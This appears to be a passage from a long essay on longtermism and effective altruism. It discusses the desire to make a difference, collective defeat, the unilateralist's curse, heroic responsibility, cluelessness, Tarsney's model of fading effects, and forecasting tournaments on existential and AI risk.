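The other argument concerns groups. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves asks the audience to imagine two donors who can each fund a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two people, and a risky one saves either five or nobody. One coin flip decides both risky projects in opposite ways, so exactly one of them succeeds. Two safe projects therefore save four people in total, while two risky ones are certain to save five. But each risky project has only an even chance of success, so by the square-root rule it is worth 1.1 to its donor, compared with 1.4 for the safe one. Both donors choose the safe project, and one more person dies than if both had taken the risk.

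Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. They recognise that benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than necessary because of false guesses. For example, two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each is wrong about where the other will be. A phone call would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help the two donors, who could know everything about each other's plans and still prefer the safe project. By contrast, if people have the same values, agree on the probabilities and maximise expected value, at least one of the best combinations of choices available to them is always stable, meaning that no one has a reason to depart from it.

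The argument from collective defeat is less secure than the one from stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues admit that it isn't conclusive, and that benevolent people who differ in how much they dislike risk to the world can face a similar problem. The two donors could also avoid collective defeat by caring about the difference they make *together*. A movement might do the same and treat its members' work as a single portfolio. But it is hard to say why the portfolio should include only the movement's work when governments and other charities are working on the same problems. Once it includes everybody's work, caring about the difference the group makes is very close to ordinary benevolence.

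Some donors mind unknown probabilities more than low ones, and most probabilities in catastrophe prevention are largely guesswork. These donors face the same problem. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball from each. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten people with the known urn and eleven with the unknown one. A woman who dislikes not knowing the odds that her own contribution will succeed may choose the known urn. If both women do so, exactly one of them wins and ten people are saved. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and eleven people would have been saved.

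St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to something like this caution but finds further faults in the standard version. We measure the difference an act makes against a baseline, usually doing nothing. Suppose that acting and doing nothing are equally likely to lead to a tornado through some untraceable chain of events, but in different circumstances. The act might then cause a tornado that wouldn't have happened, or prevent one that would have. A cautious person gives more weight to causing a tornado than to preventing one, so they do nothing, even though the odds of a tornado are the same either way. Nearly every act has untraceable effects like these, so the caution could lead to paralysis.

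St Jules suggests several repairs. One gives less weight to very large losses as well as very large gains, which removes much of the bias towards doing nothing and still favours fairly safe projects. Another takes each available option in turn as the baseline, but this can have the opposite effect from the one Evie wants. If the baseline is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people, switching to a project that is sure to save one person carries a small risk of an enormous loss, so a sufficiently risk-averse person would stay with the long shot.

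### A thousand separate gambles and a single shared one

The conflict between individual caution and the group's results is easier to see with more people. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose between saving one life for certain and taking an independent 1% chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two lives on average, but about 99% of the donors who take it will save nobody. By the square-root rule, the gamble is worth only 0.14 to a donor, while saving one life for certain is worth 1.

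If everyone plays safe, 1,000 people live. If everyone gambles, the expected total is 2,000. About ten gambles should succeed, and five are enough to match the safe total, so the chance of saving at least 1,000 people is about 97%. The chance of saving nobody is only about 1 in 23,000. This case is slightly weaker than strict collective defeat, because the gamblers have a 3% chance of doing worse. Still, most people who cared about the total would want everyone to gamble, even though nearly every gambler would save no one.

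This reassurance depends on the gambles being independent, but gifts to prevent the same catastrophe are not independent. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 200,000 people and each gift lowers its probability by 0.001 percentage points. Each gift saves two lives in expectation, and 1,000 gifts save 2,000. But together the gifts lower the probability by only one percentage point, so there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 donors make no difference and a 1% chance that they save 200,000 people. Adding more donors makes success more likely, but it doesn't produce the many separate successes that independent gamblers could rely on. Working on several dangers at once helps a little, though there are far fewer kinds of global catastrophe than donors.

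The gifts therefore remain better in expectation, but the group can no longer be confident of a good result. If someone is unwilling to see the whole movement stake its money on a 1% chance, these arguments don't remove that worry about fanaticism. The argument from stochastic dominance never relied on a group, so it still counts against choosing a sure thing merely to be sure of having achieved something oneself.

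Greaves and colleagues make a related point about ignoring tiny probabilities. The chance that Evie makes the difference is tiny, but the chance of extinction itself may be quite large. A rule of ignoring very unlikely events therefore gives Evie no reason to ignore extinction, unless she applies it to her own chance of making the difference, and then it leads to much the same problems as risk aversion does.

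### Meaning and being an actual cause

A defender of difference-making could say that, besides wanting to help others, people want their lives to mean something. Evie's gift will almost certainly change nothing, in which case she has given up $1,000 and has no result to show for it. A donor to a health charity can at least think of particular children who are probably alive because of the gift. The philosopher Bradley Monton has appealed to this wish for meaning to argue that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when the chance of success is minute.

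Causing a good outcome oneself can matter too. Most of us would feel differently about pulling a child from a pond than about standing aside for a better swimmer, even if we were right to stand aside. Greaves and colleagues accept that being directly involved in causing an outcome may have some moral importance, and connect it with what the philosopher Bernard Williams called integrity, a person's commitment to their own projects and actions. They don't say that every wish to make a difference is wrong.

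Greaves and colleagues object to people who want a meaningful life *through* benevolence. If such people learn that a preference leads to worse results for others, it is odd for them to think that acting on it makes their lives more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues compare this to Jon's choices about his own health. Suppose a severe illness would shorten his life by 20 years, and treatment would restore six of them. A mild illness would shorten it by three years, and treatment would restore two. It would be crazy for him to hope for the severe illness so that his treatment could achieve more.

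This seems right about people who say they are trying to do the most good. It applies less to a donor who openly gives partly for the satisfaction. It also complicates the charge, which critics usually make against people who work on catastrophes, that their altruism is really self-importance. A person who accepts a 99.999% chance of having changed nothing may care less about being the one who helps than a person who insists on visible results. But they may instead like the thought of being among the few who tried to save the world, and we can't infer which from their choice of cause alone.

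### The unilateralist's curse

People who have no interest in credit can still do harm by acting alone. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a technique that would do more harm than good. Each decides for itself and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would help. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With fifty equally careful laboratories, that chance rises to about 92%.

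Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can cause a result that affects everyone and that the others can't easily undo. The most optimistic member then determines whether it happens, and that member is also likely to be the most mistaken. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

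The unilateralist's curse could apply to publishing a dangerous discovery, releasing an engineered organism or cooling the planet. It doesn't apply to an ordinary gift to a health charity or a signature on a petition, because neither settles anything alone. One person or organisation really does have a large influence in the first three cases, so the curse affects people who judge their power correctly but misjudge whether using it will do good or harm.

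Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", which means being less willing to act alone than one's own judgement would suggest. People can follow it by sharing their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. They can also lower their confidence to account for others' disagreement, or leave the decision to a vote or an authority even if they remain convinced.

How far should disagreement lower someone's confidence? Suppose half of all proposals of a certain kind are good. A laboratory recognises a good proposal 20% of the time and mistakes a harmful one for good 5% of the time. When it judges in favour, the odds that the proposal is good are 0.20 to 0.05, or four to one, which is a probability of 80%. If it then learns that the other nine laboratories considered the proposal and decided against it, the odds become

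4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)⁹ ≈ 0.85,

which is a probability of about 46%. The laboratory may well still be right, but it should no longer be confident, and if the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit, it should hold back. This calculation assumes that the others really looked. If nobody else has considered the question, as is common in neglected fields, their silence is no evidence against the proposal.

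Every remedy also prevents some good acts. The following table shows how often a proposal goes ahead under different rules, given the same error rates.

| Who has to approve | Harmful proposal goes ahead | Good proposal goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 40% | 89% |
| At least two | 9% | 62% |
| A majority of the ten | 0.0003% | 0.6% |

Requiring a majority prevents almost all the harmful acts, but also almost all the good ones, because each laboratory recognises so few of the good ones. Asking for a second opinion is a much better compromise in this example. The right rule depends on the error rates, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and whether the errors are independent. Ten laboratories that have read the same misleading paper may all agree on the wrong decision.

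The curse works in the other direction when anyone can block a project. If ten officials can each veto a good vaccine programme, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 40%. The curse therefore doesn't show that everyone should have a veto. A lone dissenter who is right, such as an employee who discovers that their employer is hiding a deadly fault, may also have good reason not to wait for colleagues to agree.

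### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky originated an ideal that conflicts with this kind of deference. *Heroic Responsibility*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded, defines it as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without passing any of that responsibility to others. The phrase comes from his online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Harry tells Hermione that she hasn't finished protecting other girls from bullies when she reports the matter to a teacher. If the teacher fails, Harry says, "it's always your fault". He doesn't accept the school rules or somebody else being in charge as an excuse.

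The idea is attractive because many problems go unsolved when everyone thinks they belong to someone else. Its admirers cite E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that ships were taking guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. It wasn't his job to wonder why, but he worked out that people in the Congo were being forced to produce the rubber, and he campaigned to stop it.

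Heroic responsibility isn't the same as wanting to make a difference. Someone who cares only about getting the job done should be delighted if another person does it, and Jacinta's behaviour at the pond would fall short of the ideal. But heroic responsibility requires people to rely on their own judgement of whether others are doing enough, and the unilateralist's curse gives them reason to doubt that judgement.

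In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk since the early days of the field, argued online that the idea of heroic responsibility had become harmful. Wei Dai thought that this idea, or an equivalent that people had reached independently, was contributing to a race between AI companies to build superintelligence. Each company could say it was trying to save the world, and together they were imposing the technology on humanity without its consent. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who thought the board was obstructing the company's mission might seem obliged to fight his dismissal, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI.

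Wei Dai also argued, more generally, that destroying things is easier than helping people. If many people feel responsible for the whole world, the few with destructive values or badly biased beliefs can do more damage than the rest can repair. Societies limit this damage with informed consent, company boards and the separation of powers. An ideal that lets people override these safeguards to "get the job done" weakens them and makes it harder to criticise anyone else who overrides them. Wei Dai thought the ideal might be sensible if people could easily overcome their biases, but they can't.

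Some respondents said that this misunderstood the idea. They argued that in Yudkowsky's other writing, a person has to win *within* moral limits and without self-deception, however high the stakes. On this reading, joining a race that one expects to end in disaster is close to the opposite of heroic responsibility. One respondent added that a founder who resists dismissal by legal and honest means is behaving quite normally, which needs no special theory of heroism.

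Others thought the leaders of AI companies were mostly seeking power, which is a different motive. According to one of them, people who feel responsible for a problem stay with it after it goes out of fashion, and turn down money and status that wouldn't help them solve it. People who want power change causes more readily and work with whoever can advance them. The respondent cited James Watt as someone who had influence without seeking power, because his improved steam engine changed the world more than most politicians of his time did. Wei Dai asked how an observer could tell the two motives apart, and whether the difference mattered if power corrupted most people anyway. Wei Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who invented the phrase, had originally proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky had misapplied his own idea, others were likely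 to do the same.

Another suggestion was to keep the ideal but add a rule against acts that are very bad from the point of view of any large group. Wei Dai considered this untested and preferred to rely on existing institutions, despite their flaws. The person who suggested the rule doubted that those institutions were doing much to restrain AI companies.

Nobody in the exchange showed that the idea had changed what any company did, and Wei Dai's claim is hard to test because it includes people who reached the same view without reading Yudkowsky. The reply about moral limits fairly describes what his defenders believe. But the best-known statement of the idea is Harry's speech, in which following the rules is no excuse, and a reader who knows only the speech could easily miss those limits. The idea could therefore do harm in this shorter form even if it is sound when Yudkowsky explains it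 in full.

### Deciding for people who weren't asked

Even a person who is right about the facts and has checked them with colleagues may lack the authority to act for everyone. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this objection to their own field, the study of existential risk. They argued that it had tied itself to a narrow set of views, including longtermism, utilitarian ideas about value and great hopes for technology. A small, unrepresentative group held these views, yet their research concerned everyone's future. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to include a wider range of values and to give the public more say over which risks to accept and how to reduce them.

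This objection applies to the choice of means and to what counts as a catastrophe, not to the aim of preventing catastrophes, which few people would dispute. Someone who thinks humanity must settle other planets to fulfil its potential may regard a peaceful and permanent life on Earth as an existential catastrophe. Most people would not, and they could reasonably object to running even a small risk of extinction to avoid such a life.

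The usual reply is that doing nothing also affects people who weren't asked. If a laboratory keeps a vaccine secret until the public has debated it, the people who die in the meantime never agreed to the delay. Future people can't vote, and an electorate that cares mainly about the next few years may neglect them. Most governments haven't asked their citizens how much risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics they would accept. Refusing to act until everyone consents would leave all these risks in place.

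The reply is correct, but it doesn't give everyone the right to choose the remedy. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that it could reduce this to 8% by building the most powerful system first. If it is right, everyone is better off. But the company estimated both numbers itself, and it profits if others believe them. Its rivals may have made the same calculation about themselves. They can't all be the safest company, and their race could increase the danger to 15% even if each acted on an estimate that seemed reasonable to it.

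The objection from democratic authority is therefore much stronger against a person who takes an irreversible step that puts everyone at risk than against one who pays for research on better masks or tries to persuade a parliament to prepare for pandemics. The second kind of work leaves other people free to disagree and officials free to refuse. Large donors fall in between, because they can't pass laws but can decide which experts have jobs and which proposals reach a minister. They could answer part of the objection by funding critics as well as allies, and by publishing what they fund and why. That would make it easier for others to correct them, though it wouldn't give the public a vote on how they spend their money.

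## Foresight: the argument from ignorance and the forecasting record

A donor who publishes her reasons and welcomes criticism may still not know whether her work will do more good than harm in the long run. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and the worry is older than effective altruism. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that our causal knowledge is "utterly insufficient" to compare the effects of two actions beyond a fairly short time. If that is true of ordinary actions, it seems even more likely to be true of attempts to protect people thousands of years from now.

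### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

James Lenman put the argument in its modern form in 2000. He imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, about a century before Christ, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seemed plainly right, and nobody could have foreseen the result. Even a small act, such as delaying a couple for a few minutes, may change which child they conceive, and the effects will keep spreading through that child's descendants. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences. Lenman concluded that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, can't guide our choices.

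One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. In 2016 Greaves accepted this reply for cases of what she called simple cluelessness. Delaying the couple might lead to the birth of a dictator, but it might just as easily prevent one, and we have no reason to think that either is more likely. With equal chances of gaining and losing X lives, the expected value is zero, however large X is. The actual outcome may still be very good or very bad, but that gives us no reason to choose one act over the other.

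Greaves thought that other cases, which she called complex, are harder, because we have reasons to expect particular good effects and particular bad ones but no good way to weigh them. Missile defence is an example. It could stop a nuclear warhead launched by accident, but it could also make a rival country fear that it can no longer retaliate, and so build more missiles or keep them ready to fire at short notice. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, and building ten systems instead of one wouldn't make them average out, because the rival's fear would grow too. Suppose a billion lives are at stake, and the system might change the chance of war by between −0.1 and +0.1 percentage points. Its expected effect is then somewhere between a million lives saved and a million lost, and we need evidence about how rivals behave to narrow the range.

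Greaves's examples included charities that work on health in poor countries. Saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, which affects economic growth, politics and the environment. So cluelessness isn't an argument for funding bed nets instead of catastrophe prevention, unless the donor has a reason to set the distant effects aside.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about altruism under deep uncertainty, argued in 2025 that our position is worse than Greaves's complex cases suggest. Besides lacking good probabilities for the possible outcomes, we have never thought of many of them and understand others only vaguely, a condition he calls unawareness. A physicist in 1900 who wondered whether research on radioactivity would be good for humanity could not have given a probability to a war between submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In his view we can't assume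 that the outcomes we have missed cancel out, because the ones we have thought of may be a biased sample. He thinks that any single figure for an act's expected value would be arbitrary, and that we should use a range. If the range for the difference in expected value between two acts includes both gains and losses, impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer either act.

This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but it applies to almost every other choice, including doing nothing. People who accept it still have to choose, and many would rely on the effects they can foresee. They could still try to prevent a pandemic that would kill people now alive, but they would have to stop claiming that the work is worth trillions of future lives.

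### Tarsney's model of fading effects

Others think that we can assign probabilities to the far future, but that our influence on it fades. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, separates two versions of this doubt. The first is that nothing we could do would make a lasting difference, even if we knew everything relevant. The second is that some acts would, but we can't tell which. Tarsney finds the second much more plausible, which suggests to Tarsney that we lack knowledge more than power. An ordinary person who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them.

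His model compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme produces 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics instead raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount, p. This matters until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity may die out anyway, or, if it has already died out, another intelligent species may evolve or arrive from elsewhere. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, and the expected value of the research is

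p × ∫ v(t) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where v(t) is the value of having a civilisation in year t. The integral adds up the years from the end of the next millennium until the universe, or the Earth, can no longer support life.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on survival, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that time, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He regards this as a very cautious figure. If people stay on Earth and have six billion years of healthy life between them each year, the formula simplifies to roughly

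2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, which means the effect of the research must last more than 80 million years on average.

The result is very different if humanity spreads to other stars. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, and Tarsney assumes that each supports 300 million people. The threshold mentioned earlier, 1.3% per century or an r of about 0.000135 per year, comes from this case. The table shows the good done by the research as a multiple of the good done by the health programme.

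| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows which row or column is right, and averaging over them favours the research. Someone who gives even a 1% probability to the combination of settlement and one nullifying event per million years should value the research at over 400,000 times the health programme. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For everyone else, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

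Tarsney's model is a good answer to the claim that fading influence alone defeats longtermism, but it doesn't answer Greaves or DiGiovanni, because it assumes precise probabilities and a positive p. If the pandemic research makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, perhaps because a dangerous virus escapes, p is negative and the same integral multiplies the harm.

### Few acts, but perhaps this one

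Thorstad argues that longtermism holds for far fewer decisions than its supporters suggest. He gives three reasons. The probability of a long-run effect may fall faster than its size grows, so huge effects add little to expected value. Similar evidence for bad effects may balance the evidence for good ones. And people often haven't thought of the options that would do the most for the future, so the best option they consider is one with good short-term results. He accepts that there may be exceptions, and treats the asteroid survey as a promising one because astronomers understand both the danger and what detection achieves.

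Longtermists can accept most of this and reply that preventing extinction is another exception, because extinction is permanent, or nearly so. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that replacements for humanity would appear no more than once in a million years. If everyone dies this century, we know that nobody will be alive in the year 10,000, even if we can't foresee who would otherwise live then. Survival may not last as long as extinction would, but the near-permanence of extinction explains why someone might foresee one very long effect and almost nothing else about the future.

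But the reply works only if those people's lives would be good on the whole. Someone may be able to foresee that an act will help humanity survive, and so how long its effect may last, but not whether the resulting future will contain more happiness than misery. In that case, they don't know whether the effect is an improvement.

### Is the future good on balance?

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) explores what follows if we can't answer that question. In the strong version, we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, and should treat every possible utopia as exactly as likely as a matching dystopia. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, but preventing extinction is still worth something because it saves the people alive at the time.

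Kruus applies this to the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie studied. Counting only people now alive reduces the loss from an extinction-level pandemic from 10¹⁶ years of life to 4 × 10¹¹. This loss is 25,000 times smaller, so each year of life saved should cost 25,000 times more. In the model that originally gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life, the new cost should be about $450,000 to $1.25 million. Kruus's figures of about $4,500 to $12,600 appear to leave out the assumption that the programme removes only 1% of the risk. With the correct figures, the programme is much less cost-effective than the best health charities in all three models, whereas Kruus found that it could still compete with them in one. None of these figures includes lives saved in pandemics that would not cause extinction, which are a large part of the ordinary case for biosecurity.

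A slight lean towards optimism changes the result. Kruus calculates how likely a good future has to be for its expected value to reach 10¹⁴ lives. If the future population is 10¹⁸, the probability has to be about 50.01%, and if it is 10²⁴, 50.00000001%. If it is only 10¹⁴, a good future has to be certain. For someone who is 60% confident that a vast future will be good, and thinks it would otherwise be equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain.

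Kruus questions whether we are entitled to that lean, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict history either, since knowledge shapes it. This rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but we can still expect researchers to find some vaccine for a disease. People also generally try to avoid suffering, which is a reason to expect more good than bad. Kruus replies that humans may be a small minority of future minds, and that many farmed and wild animals probably have bad lives already. Because there are specific reasons on both sides, the case looks more like Greaves's complex cluelessness than a coin toss. If so, a probability of exactly 50% is no better supported than one of 60%.

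People who dislike risk may hesitate to prevent extinction even if they expect a good future, because survival also makes terrible futures possible. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, works out what this could imply. He assumes that a long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance and a value of 10¹⁹, measured in years of very happy life. A long miserable future has a value of −10¹⁹, but only a 1 in 10 million chance. Most of the remaining probability is on a mediocre future with a value of 10¹¹. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes all three slightly more likely. Its expected value is about a billion years of very happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

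Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In his example, the rule raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power of 1.5. A birdwatcher who follows it would value an even chance of 100 new species or none about as much as a guaranteed 35, since 0.5¹·⁵ is about 0.35. Even this moderate caution reduces the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and raises the weight of the miserable one from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The donation now gains about 6 million units of value by making the better futures more likely, but loses about 15 million by making the miserable one more likely. By this rule, the donor should prefer doing nothing, and hastening a painless extinction would be better still.

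Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to act on this, and remains agnostic about whether it refutes longtermists' values. The conclusion holds for many different probabilities of extinction, but is much more sensitive to the chance of a miserable future, which he simply assumes. If that chance is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the donation's loss falls to about 1.5 million units and preventing extinction becomes the better choice again. Preventing extinction can also be the better choice if the money improves the future as well as making it more likely, or if art, science and other achievements make the happy future worth more than about two and a half times what Pettigrew assumes. A cautious donor might therefore put more money into preventing lasting tyranny or cruelty, and less into survival alone.

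### What a forecasting record can test

Someone who tries to prevent a catastrophe may need to foresee that a technology is coming, that it will be dangerous, and that their own work will reduce the danger. A person can have one of these skills without the others. In 2015, someone might have correctly predicted rapid progress in AI but been wrong to think it would threaten human survival. Someone else might have been right about both and then paid for research that mainly helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

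The best-known evidence on expert judgement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that the experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and that nobody can predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Tarsney thinks this may be too pessimistic, because the forecasts in Tetlock's data moved closer to chance but remained significantly better than it. He also knows of no body of forecasts covering events more than a century ahead, so the failures at five or ten years are only indirect evidence about the timescales that matter to longtermists.

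The best forecasters make errors about twice as large a year before an event as just before it, and Kruus extrapolates from this that they would do no better than chance within a century. That extends a one-year trend a long way. Some things are also easier to predict than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

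Preventing a catastrophe doesn't always require a precise forecast either. A government that stockpiles masks needs to know that a pandemic is likely at some point, not when it will start or which virus will cause it. Foresight matters more when the danger is new, or when the remedy could do harm.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on the risks themselves. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster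 teams with expert teams, and everyone debated again and revised their forecasts.

In 2022 the organisers could not check the accuracy of forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the results with the institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

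| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups' figures for extinction are well below Ord's one in six, although his estimate also covers permanent disasters that leave people alive. But even a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people is alarming, since it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

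Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

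There are other reasons for caution. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts weren't a neutral sample of their professions. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The wording probably affects practised forecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

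Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. This would favour the superforecasters if the skill carried over to predicting events. But as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters did better only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

### How the forecasts have turned out

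By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities the groups assigned in 2022 to the progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
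| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same problem had appeared in an earlier contest. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores in 2021 and compared them with the results over the next two years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

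Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

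These results don't show who is right about the danger, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. But people who expect powerful AI sooner also expect more risk from it. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. So the surprisingly fast progress on AI tests gives superforecasters a reason to worry more, but by their own estimates still less than the experts do.

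The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters considered 1% likely and experts 9%. Even this question is mainly about technology. Hardly anyone expected extinction by 2030, so humanity's survival until then will be very weak evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts for 2100.

### Matthews changes his mind

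In a 2015 article, Matthews criticised the focus on AI at an effective altruism conference, treating it as a speculative distraction from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. Several people he met at the conference went on to do work on AI that he now considers very important. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. Like MacAskill in 2025, he now trusts the effective altruism community's forecasts much more.

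His change of mind is striking because he was one of the best-known critics. He also gave recent examples that are easier to check than the mood of a conference. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts with roots in the movement, made predictions about AI in 2025 that he judged very accurate. Their main mistake was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn.

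But Matthews wasn't drawing a random sample of forecasts. He acknowledged that the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, had made predictions that went badly wrong. He now works for a large funder of AI safety, although that doesn't make his account of his own mistake less believable. The people he had dismissed disagreed, and still disagree, about how dangerous AI is. But they were all open to the idea that it might soon transform society, and he conceded only that they were right about that.

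This largely fails to answer the strongest part of his 2015 complaint, that nobody knew how much a gift lowered the risk. Rapid progress in AI makes it more reasonable to work on the problem, but donors can't tell from it what their gifts achieve. Judging whether AI safety work has changed anything requires looking at the movement's own record.

Participants in these tournaments were never asked to predict the effect of their own grants, research or campaigns on the risk, so the tournaments don't test the skill most needed for controllable influence. Existing estimates of that effect differ widely. Tarsney cautiously assumes that $1 million increases the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, while a figure he takes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, implies about 10⁻⁷, which is five million times as large. Both estimates are based on the assumption that the money helps.

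## Statistical studies: how much single people change outcomes

Economists and political scientists have measured the effect of individual people on outcomes such as a country's economic growth, the output of a scientific field or the way people vote, though nobody can yet measure the effect of one grant on the much larger question of extinction risk. The main difficulty is separating a person's effect from that of the circumstances. An economy may boom because of its leader, but a boom also helps a leader stay in office. The most convincing studies therefore use cases where chance removed somebody, or where researchers chose at random whom to approach.

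### Leaders who died in office

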